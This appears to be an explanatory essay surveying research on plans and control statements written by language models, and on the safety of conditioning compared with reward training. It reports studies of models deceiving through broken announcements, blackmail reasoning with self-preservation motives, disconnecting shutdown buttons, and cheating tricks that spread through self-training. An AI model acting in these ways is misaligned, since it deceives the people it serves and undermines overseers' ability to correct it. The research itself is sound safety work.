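A model can write its own control statement, as Trelawney does with its goals and Mancelle with its predicted features. If the statement is in plain English, a person can read and edit it before the model produces the output. This is only useful if the model then does what the statement describes. In recent tests, agents often departed from their own plans, especially long ones. Editing a model's notes worked well on some tasks and hardly at all on others, particularly where the model could answer without them.

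### Stating an intention before each sentence

The simplest method needs no training. In *SWI*, Yin, Hwang and Carenini (2025) told Llama 3 8B to state its intent between a pair of tags before every sentence, and to make each statement explain the sentence after it. They call this Speaking with Intent. When summarising an article about a dog, for example, the model wrote that it would describe the dog's trick, described it, and then wrote that it would mention the dog's other interests.

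| Task | Ordinary prompt | With stated intents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions, accuracy | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Summaries, word overlap with a human summary | 17.1 | 19.0 |

Some of the gain in mathematics may come from the model writing more before it answers, since asking it to think step by step gave a score of 53.0. Asking for a complete plan at the start gave only 49.5, worse than no plan. The large gain on multiple-choice questions is hard to interpret because the ordinary prompt scored below random guessing on two of the eight benchmarks, which may reflect a problem with the answer format or the scoring. The summaries contained a smaller share of unsupported facts but left out more of the facts in the human summaries.

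On average, human raters scored the match between the stated intents and the text that followed at 2.4 to 2.9 out of 3, depending on the dataset. To catch raters who weren't paying attention, Yin and colleagues included examples with reversed intents. About 60 per cent of the raters marked these as coherent, so the ratings are weak evidence. Even a careful rater could judge only whether an intent matched the next sentence, not whether the intent influenced that sentence.

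### A planner that is usually wrong

Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024), in *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, used a separate network for planning. They used a program to sort the sentences of about 285,000 Wikipedia articles into 1,024 groups of similar sentences, which they call writing actions. For instance, one group gives people's birthplaces and another describes their education. The planner takes the article so far and predicts the group of the next sentence. The writer, a small language model, receives that prediction and writes the sentence.

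During training, the writer can receive either the true group of the next sentence or the planner's prediction of it. At run time the next sentence doesn't exist, so the writer can receive only the prediction. The planner picks the right group 24.7 per cent of the time, which is good for 1,024 options but means that the writer usually receives the wrong group.

The table shows how this affected GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. None of the three writers had access to the true groups during testing.

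| Writer trained with | Perplexity | Sentences that fit the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same meaningless action every time | 26.7 | |
| True actions | 26.9 | About 40% |
| The planner's guesses | 25.6 | About 20% |

The posterior formula explains the trade-off. A writer trained perfectly on true actions would follow the action every time, because a true action always fits the sentence after it. If it were trained on the planner's guesses instead, it would follow them only about 25 per cent of the time, which is about how often they fit. Training on guesses teaches the writer how often the planner's guesses are right, which improves its predictions but makes the plan less effective at controlling what it writes.

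A writer that ignored the plan and wrote exactly like Wikipedia would match the plan about 25 per cent of the time, because that is how often the plan matches the real article. The 20 per cent match rate is therefore no evidence of control, although the lower perplexity shows that the plan helped the writer predict text. The writer trained on true actions predicted text worse but followed its plans more often, and the order of topics in its articles was more typical of Wikipedia. A follow-up, *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (2024), has the planner predict several sentences ahead and gives the writer several possible sequences, so that less depends on a single guess.

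A person can replace one of these writing actions with another, but can't do the same with the summaries in future summary prediction, the method that Mahajan and colleagues tested on path-finding puzzles and general text. Each summary is a list of numbers produced by a second language model that reads the text from right to left. The model that writes the text never receives this list as input, so users have nothing to read or set.

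Models can also plan without writing the plan down. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) looks for cases where a model's internal state encodes a later token before the model writes it, and this affects the tokens in between. Gemma 2 2B planned on some tasks and improvised on others, with no clear rule. A model that writes a plan may therefore also have a different, unwritten one.

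### Do agents carry out their plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then act one step at a time with the plan still in context. A program checked whether each agent had carried out every step in the stated order, ignoring extra actions in between. On three sets of tasks, agents kept to the whole plan in 12 to 45 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the task. On a fourth set, which also involved web browsing, they did so in 42 to 68 per cent of runs. The table gives the range across the three models for the first three sets.

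| Steps in the plan | Household tasks in a simulator | Web browsing | Fixing software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–5 | 37–50% | 25–39% | 13–26% |
| 6–7 | 5–21% | 13–31% | 4–16% |
| 8–10 | 0–1% | 9–13% | 6–21% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 4–11% | 0–4% |

This standard is demanding, since an agent that carried out each step with a probability of 80 per cent would complete only 33 per cent of five-step plans and 11 per cent of ten-step plans. The figures are also rough, because it's often unclear whether an agent has followed its plan. When two people checked 100 of the household runs, they agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the program.

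Software can enforce a plan by giving the model the steps to follow. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48 per cent with the plan only as context to 92 per cent with the best enforced method. But that method carries out several plans and chooses the best result. Enforcing one fixed plan is closer to making a model keep to what it wrote, and it raised success only to 56 per cent. On the fourth set of tasks, enforcing one fixed plan lowered DeepSeek-V4's success from 47 to 37 per cent, so departing from a plan can be the right decision.

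Agents also sometimes follow their own habits instead of a plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software. The developers wrote the plan, which had four steps: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. When Liu and colleagues removed the second step, two of the four models often reproduced the bug anyway. When they moved that step after the fix, one model still reproduced the bug before fixing it. The plans clearly had some influence, though, because a plan with a step missing often led to worse results than no plan. Repeating the full plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, which fits the evidence that a statement loses influence as more text follows it.

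Models sometimes break their own statements deliberately. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played repeated games in which they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned in private to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they broke. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. The private plan therefore predicted the model's actions much better than the public announcement did.

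### Did the plan cause the output?

Suppose the shop's model writes "I will apologise and refund the delivery charge" and then does both. The complaint may have made a refund likely even without the plan. To test this, the shop can keep the complaint the same, change the plan to offer a voucher instead, and let the model continue. If the model still offers a refund, the plan didn't determine what it offered.

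Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on 12 models with four tasks. In each task, a fixed rule determined which answer should follow from the edited notes. In one, the model marked a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and adding up the points. The researchers then changed some of the ticks and asked for the total again. The table shows how often the final answer of Qwen3-235B, the largest model, agreed with the notes.

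| Task | Edited notes | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking chemistry | Checklist | 83% | 83% |
| Checking a statement against a table | Database query | 66% | 77% |
| Checking a factual claim | Answers to smaller questions | 45% | 12% |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each step | 74% | 17% |

The model needs the checklist to work out the chemistry mark, but it can work out a program's output directly from the code, and when it does, editing the record makes little difference. The smaller models varied a lot, but on three of the four tasks they agreed with their notes before the edit and not after it in about 20% of cases.

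Edits that introduced a mistake generally changed the answer more reliably than edits that corrected one. This makes reading a plan and fixing its errors less useful as a way to improve the answer.

Somov and colleagues also tried telling models to treat the notes as the ultimate truth, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Training Qwen3 8B to prefer answers that followed the edits raised its consistency from 52 to 73 per cent on chemistry marking but did not improve it on fact-checking. Having the model pass the notes to a program that worked out the answer was the most effective remedy, and nearly closed the gap in most cases. The shop could likewise have its software issue every refund listed in an approved plan. This works only for decisions that a program can derive from the plan.

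### Two problems with editing the text

Editing a model's text can overstate how much the model relied on its original words. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used puzzles in which the model looks up one invented name after another and writes each one down. When they changed a name in the text, Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer 88.2 per cent of the time. When they left the text alone and replaced the model's activations at that point, it switched 76.9 per cent of the time. The rates may differ because the model can reread the changed words after a text edit.

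The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps as the puzzles got longer. Replacing activations changed its answer as predicted in 68 per cent of cases on two-step puzzles but only 30 per cent on six-step ones. The text edit matters most for steering a model, because that is what users will do. Anyone who reads the plan as an explanation of the output needs the stricter activation test.

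A text edit can also understate a plan's influence, because the model may restore what the editor removed. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied reasoning that ended in a model blackmailing someone. They removed a sentence, let the model continue, and removed the same idea each time it returned. Statements about self-preservation, the model's stated motive, disappeared within about four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) likewise reports that planning sentences influence a model's later reasoning more than recalled facts or calculations do.

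Macar and colleagues then inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences shifted the plan in the next few words 65 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for sentences the model had generated. But the handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, whereas the model's own could eliminate blackmail in some cases. A user who dislikes a plan may therefore do better to have the model write several more and choose one than to rewrite it by hand.

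### Plans that can't come true

A hindsight label is true unless the annotator makes a mistake, but a plan that a model writes before its output may turn out to be false. The model can usually carry out a plan such as "three short paragraphs" because that depends only on what it writes, but other plans depend on events outside the text.

Suppose the shop's agent plans to look up a parcel, refund the delivery charge and tell the customer the parcel will arrive on Thursday. The lookup then shows the parcel is lost. In the shop's training file, every reply labelled "says the parcel will arrive on Thursday" does say so. The file has no examples of a writer who found the description was wrong and dropped it. The better the model has learned to follow its descriptions, the more likely it is to tell the customer Thursday anyway.

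The shop could add records of agents that wrote their plans first, including plans that failed. These would teach the model when to give up on a plan. But they would also bring back the weakness of ordinary instruction data, where the text doesn't always match the request, so the model would learn to follow its plans less closely. Cornille and colleagues' two writers show both sides of this choice.

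*LLM-BabyBench* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in a simulated world of rooms and objects. A model planned all its actions in advance and got no feedback while the software carried them out. When something blocked its way, the model repeated the same action eight more times, and its later actions started from the wrong position.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that promise things their software can't do, such as acting after they have stopped running. The shop's request for a reply that "promises to write again tomorrow" can lead to this mistake. The employee who wrote the original email could keep that promise, but a chatbot that stops when the conversation ends can't, so its reply would fit the control statement and still mislead the customer.

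A robot model that writes a plan before moving can write a feasible one and still do something else. *Do What You Say* (2025) points out that these models learn to copy demonstrated movements, with no separate reward for matching the plan. Its remedy is to check possible movements against the plan at run time.

An agent can also revise its plan after each step. In the experiments by Oota and colleagues, revising the plan beat keeping it fixed by 4 to 11 percentage points on the household tasks, but the fixed plan did better on software repair for two of the three models. Revision also weakens the user's control, because a person who approved the first plan hasn't approved the new one.

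## Is a model directed by descriptions safer than one trained for reward?

A model directed by descriptions may be safer if the requests are modest and the model has trained only on human examples. A model that imitates text or gameplay fitting a description should stay close to things people have done, whereas a model trained to maximise a score may find a harmful way to raise it. The advantage shrinks when few people could fulfil the request, or when the model keeps training on its own output. Most of the evidence on both sides consists of arguments and thought experiments. In the most relevant experiment, bad behaviour tied to a label also appeared when the label was absent.

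### Staying close to the examples

Sam Marks argued for conditioning in 2022, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. If you adjust an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat, you get a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, whereas you get an ordinary cat if you ask an image generator for a picture captioned "cat". Marks expects agents to differ in the same way, because a decision transformer asked for a high score imitates people who earned one.

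An agent that learns by trial and error may break vases before it learns not to, but a model trained on records of people's behaviour takes no actions during training. The records reflect values that the score leaves out. If the people in them never knocked over a vase, the model probably won't either, even if the score ignores vases. Marks also expects such a model to invent fewer new behaviours, including ways to cheat, deceive or resist shutdown.

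Marks describes these points as sketches of arguments and doesn't claim much confidence in them. The approach also needs people who can demonstrate the task safely. People can safely demonstrate how to run a kitchen, but perhaps not how to manage a smart power grid. Training on human feedback only needs people who can judge the results.

Staying close to human behaviour also helps less when good and bad behaviour look alike, as Marks acknowledges. For example, the sentence "I have refunded the delivery charge" is equally typical of emails from the shop's staff whether or not anyone has made the refund.

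### Three ways to ask for a high score

The risk depends on how the user asks. Marks describes three options: naming a fixed score, asking for a percentile of past scores, or weighting each output by the exponential of its score. Gontier and colleagues used a version of the exponential method to choose targets for text adventures.

Suppose a program scores the shop's replies. It has no access to the accounts, so it gives the highest score to a false promise of a full refund. The table shows what a perfectly trained model would write.

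| Request | Curt (2 points) | Warm (5) | Real refund of delivery charge (8) | False promise (15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Exactly 8 points | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Top tenth of scores | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Exponential weighting | 0.1% | 1.2% | 8.2% | 90.5% |
| Exactly 15 points | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A fixed target is safe only if the user picks a safe number. Exponential weighting depends on the scale of the points. If the shop divided them all by ten, false promises would fall to 0.3 per cent. This weighting gives the same solution as reward training with a KL penalty, and Marks considers it the riskiest of the three.

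Asking for a percentile makes the model a quantilizer, which Marks prefers. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference distribution by score and imitates only the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that maximise a score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximiser told to win money on the stock market, which would do so even if it caused a crash.

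This limits the damage from a faulty score. If an action makes up a share p of the reference distribution, it can make up at most p/q of the top fraction q, however high its score. With q at one tenth, no action can become more than ten times as common as before. In the table, the false promise reaches that limit. The protection weakens as q gets smaller, because asking for the top millionth allows a millionfold increase.

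*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned model as a natural way to build a quantilizer, but expresses doubt about the benefits. Ryan Carey examined those benefits in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019). If the demonstrations are good enough and the score overestimates performance, quantilizing has a better guarantee than either plain imitation or maximisation. If the score underestimates performance, one of those two does better.

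### The shutdown button

*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* applies the same reasoning to shutdown. In its example, a player tries to get a high score in an Atari game. In 1 per cent of games, a supervisor presses a button that ends the game and cuts the score to zero. The player can disconnect the button without giving up a move, so an agent trained to maximise its score should always disconnect it.

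Suppose that only 1 per cent of the recorded players disconnected the button, that they otherwise played no better than the rest, and that players who left it connected lost one game in a hundred to a shutdown. The button would then be disconnected in 1.01 per cent of the high-scoring games, compared with 1 per cent of all games. A decision transformer prompted for a high score would almost always leave the button connected.

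This result depends on the records and on the request. Commenters on the essay point out that people will ask for scores nobody has achieved. If such a score were possible only with the button disconnected, a model that generalises well might work that out and disconnect it. The essay's author replies that a model might still avoid disconnecting the button because doing so was so rare in the records. The thought experiment can't resolve this disagreement about how models behave outside their training data.

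### A predictor with no goals of its own

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, by a writer who goes by porby, argues more broadly that predictors can be part of corrigible systems, which let people correct them or turn them off. Next-token training scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't reward a model for making a worse prediction now to bring about something later. An ideal predictor therefore has no goal that a shutdown would frustrate, and ordinary software around it can turn it off.

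A model directed by descriptions can still write the words of a character who has goals. porby distinguishes goals that appear in the output from goals that belong to the model. The user selects the goals in the output with learned condition tokens, such as one for niceness and another for correctness, each with its own number. In porby's example, a reply with high niceness and low correctness cheerfully explains that dolphins have thumbs inside their flippers.

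Separate conditions also stop a model from making up for wrong answers by being very nice, which it can do when a single reward adds niceness and correctness together. With a token for each, the user can ask for both. porby thinks people may not be able to label enough examples for many such conditions, and suggests using data that a program can check, such as arithmetic, or having an AI supply the labels. The model might still learn a condition slightly wrongly, but porby finds that much less worrying than a mistake in a reward, because training doesn't push the model to maximise the condition.

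One of porby's proposed tests for hidden goals cuts real texts in half and lets the model write new second halves. A program then scores the real and generated versions against many possible goals. If the model's versions consistently score higher for one goal, the model may be pursuing it. Control statements are meant to change the output, so when the model is given them, the real texts would need to carry the same statements. The test also can't cover every possible goal, and porby had not run it when submitting the essay.

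### Does reward training produce something different?

The mathematics of the KL penalty suggests that reward training could also produce a conditioned predictor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible but uncertain in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Reward training has to build into the weights the condition that a control statement would supply in the input. If describing the right sort of helpful character takes a lot of information, it may be simpler for training to produce an agent with its own goal that works out what earns reward.

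Reward training might also start from the part of the model that predicts goal-seeking people. It could keep the parts that plan and discard the rest, since the model no longer has to predict everyone else. To make this less likely, Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary pretraining into the reward training or using a KL penalty.

The evidence doesn't settle this question. porby points out that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after fine-tuning, so the process changed more than its developers intended. But poor calibration isn't evidence that a model has goals.

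Reward training may be safer in one respect. Pretraining spreads a model's predictions widely, so the model sometimes writes things no person would. Training on human approval narrows the output to what people accept. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think this loss of variety, usually seen as a defect, could make models safer.

### Planning on a character's behalf

A model that predicts a chess grandmaster's next move has to work out much of what the grandmaster would, and one that predicts a fraudster's next email may have to work out how to deceive the victim. A model trained only to predict can therefore have the ability to pursue goals, and a control statement can trigger it. If a shop asks for a reply that "gets the customer to drop the complaint", the customer suffers the same harm whether the goal belongs to the model or to the employee it imitates.

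porby accepts that a predictor can write dangerous instructions. The reply is that an ideal predictor has no reason to disguise its internal workings, because a disguise wouldn't improve the next prediction. Tools that read activations should therefore be able to reveal the fraudster's plan. An agent with its own goals might hide them from such tools, especially if its training rewarded it for what the tools reported. This is a reason to expect that developers could inspect a predictor more easily, but it doesn't protect the customer unless someone does inspect it.

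The argument also assumes an ideal predictor. porby points out a gap in it when a model predicts text that depends on its own predictions. If the model is predicting what it will write, any answer it gives will be correct, so training doesn't determine which one it chooses. An agent that reads its own earlier output is at least close to this situation.

### Who would write such a thing?

A control statement also gives the model evidence about who wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a request for an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would most likely have been human champions, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been computers. If someone asks a future model for a complete solution to a hard research problem, the most likely author may also be an AI. A model that expects some AIs to be dangerous might then write what a dangerous AI would write.

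Suppose the model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a manipulative AI wrote any given text, and treats that AI as able to match any description it chose. If one human text in 100 fits the request, the probability that the AI wrote the output is about 1 per cent. That probability rises to 99 per cent if only one human text in a million fits.

Unusual details don't have this effect by themselves. People and AIs have both rarely written about a neighbour's tortoise, so a request for such a text is little evidence of which of them the author is. The danger comes from requests that an AI could fulfil much more easily than a person, or that a manipulative AI would have a reason to fulfil.

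Hubinger and colleagues propose some remedies that change the description. A user could request text from a trusted website, dated before powerful AI existed, or describe a world in which a disaster has stopped the production of computer chips. But each extra condition can make the situation less likely, and a capable enough AI could fake the evidence. A user could also divide a large task into smaller requests, but feeding each answer into the next request recreates the problem, because the combined work soon becomes more than a person could have produced.

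Hubinger and colleagues' simplest remedy is to ask the model only for what people could plausibly achieve, and to use other methods for anything beyond that. A decision transformer makes this easier because the user can specify the exact score they want. But a careless user can also easily ask for far too high a score, and in that case Hubinger and colleagues consider a decision transformer more dangerous than ordinary reward training.

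The argument is largely theoretical. In one illustration, GPT-3.5 wrote an article on the future of AI that ended by crediting "an AI writer". When asked to give the author at the start instead, it named someone called Sophia. However, GPT-3.5 had already been trained as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

Tice and colleagues' experiment with stories about AIs is a partial reply. Their model chose bad actions much less often after reading about well-behaved AIs, so developers can influence how a model expects an AI to act. The result doesn't show that the model would write safely when a request pointed to an AI far more capable than any in the stories.

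### Training on its own successes

A model that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore considers letting the model act, adding its attempts to the training data, and raising the requested score as results improve. This removes the fixed reference distribution that the quantilizer's guarantee depended on.

Marks argues that bad behaviour would still spread slowly enough for people to notice it. Suppose people train a model on 10,000 attempts and ask it for one in the top 5 per cent, a group of 500. One attempt in that group got the highest score by using a trick that fools the scorer. A capable model might understand the trick from that one example. But if it used the trick every time, it would badly mispredict the other 499 attempts in the group, so training should limit the trick to about 0.2 per cent of the model's responses to that request.

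The next rounds are less reassuring. The table assumes that the trick always gets a top score, that the model learns perfectly, and that each round replaces all the model's earlier attempts. Marks suggests drawing half the data from humans to limit the change, and the last column shows that version.

| Round | Attempts using the trick, model data only | Attempts using the trick, half human data |
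| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Keeping human records as half of the data barely delays the takeover, because requesting a high percentile still selects the model's high-scoring attempts. A developer could calculate the percentile from the human records alone and train the model to imitate only those records. That would restore the guarantee, but the model would again be unable to surpass people.

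Other behaviours, such as disconnecting the shutdown button, would spread far more slowly. Disconnecting it improves the chance of a high score by only about 1 per cent each time. Under the same idealised assumptions, repeatedly selecting high-scoring games would therefore take about 460 rounds to raise the share of players who do it from 1 to 50 per cent. The behaviours that raise the score most spread fastest, and these include the most effective ways to cheat.

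People would still have some chance to intervene. If they read 100 of the model's attempts, chosen at random, they would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing the trick in round 1 and a 98 per cent chance in round 2. Recognising it may be harder, since a false promise looks like good service to anyone who can't check the accounts.

Marks proposed several experiments to measure this. One uses a simulated garden where an agent should water tomatoes but can put a bucket on its head so that they all appear watered. Another measures how soon an agent discovers a bug in the game Qbert that gives unlimited points. Both mainly test whether cheating appears gradually or all at once. A third would train a model to summarise text, using a fixed reward model to score the summaries, and compare conditioning with ordinary reward training.

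ALT, the method that replaces scores with phrases, comes close to the third experiment. When a user asks for an "Excellent" summary, the model imitates summaries with scores in roughly the top fifth. The reward model scored ALT's summaries higher than PPO's, but GPT-4 rated the two equally. ALT may have started to exploit the reward model, or the reward model and GPT-4 may have applied different criteria. The comparison doesn't show whether exploitation would have developed more slowly with conditioning, which is what Marks wanted to know.

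### Keeping bad behaviour behind a label

If developers label bad training text instead of deleting it, the model can still produce such text on request. The shop may not mind that its model can still be curt, but a developer who labels deceit or dangerous advice has to know whether that behaviour will stay off. Dearnaley's proposal, for instance, relies on blocking the tag at run time.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether a model can confine bad behaviour to such a mode. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model to name a quarantine mode. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave badly in this mode and well everywhere else. A further 300 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text helped the model keep its existing abilities.

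After the model had some general training on conversations, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, always with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. The labels came before the text and described a setting, so this isn't hindsight labelling. But the method raises the same question of whether a label can keep what the model learns under it from affecting its behaviour when the label is absent.

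When tested without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that saw the same system prompts but had neither the special documents nor the new token. On six other tests of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with forbidden requests, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. Harmless habits in the same training data, such as answering in German, still carried over, as intended.

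O'Brien and colleagues then changed a few words in the system prompt. None of the versions below contained the special token.

| System prompt | Harmful advice | Other bad behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

With the ordinary word "quarantine" in the prompt, the model gave harmful advice about as often as the model without the special documents did under the plain prompt. The special token wasn't used, so blocking it wouldn't have prevented this. These cues had no effect before the harmful fine-tuning, when every version of the prompt produced rates of 0 and 2 per cent. The fine-tuning had linked the harmful behaviour to the general idea of a special mode as well as to the token.

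Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models for giving dangerous advice inside the mode. Models trained on documents covering several kinds of misconduct still behaved well outside the mode in every run, but those trained on documents about only one kind behaved badly outside it in at least one run. In another version, the reward also depended on following detailed formatting instructions. Adding similar instructions to the test questions brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the token. Telling a model that it was not in the mode often triggered the behaviour too, much as asking Mancelle to avoid a concept sometimes steered it towards that concept.

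More documents didn't reliably make the boundary stronger. In a separate set of runs, the rate of harmful advice rose from 26 to 38 per cent when the model was trained on 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model retains the examples of bad behaviour better than the condition attached to them. The same method did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed effects in one with 550 billion.

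Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that adds an ordinary instruction to behave badly during the harmful fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. It reduced harmful advice more than the special token did, had similar effects on the other tests and needed no special documents. Earlier work had found that with this method, too, the model can behave badly when a later prompt resembles the instruction.

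A developer who has to train on data that includes bad behaviour is better off labelling it. But the rates of 0 and 2 per cent before the harmful fine-tuning suggest that a developer who can identify such data at this late stage should leave it out. Maini and colleagues found the opposite in pretraining, where removing unsafe text made harmful requests succeed more often.
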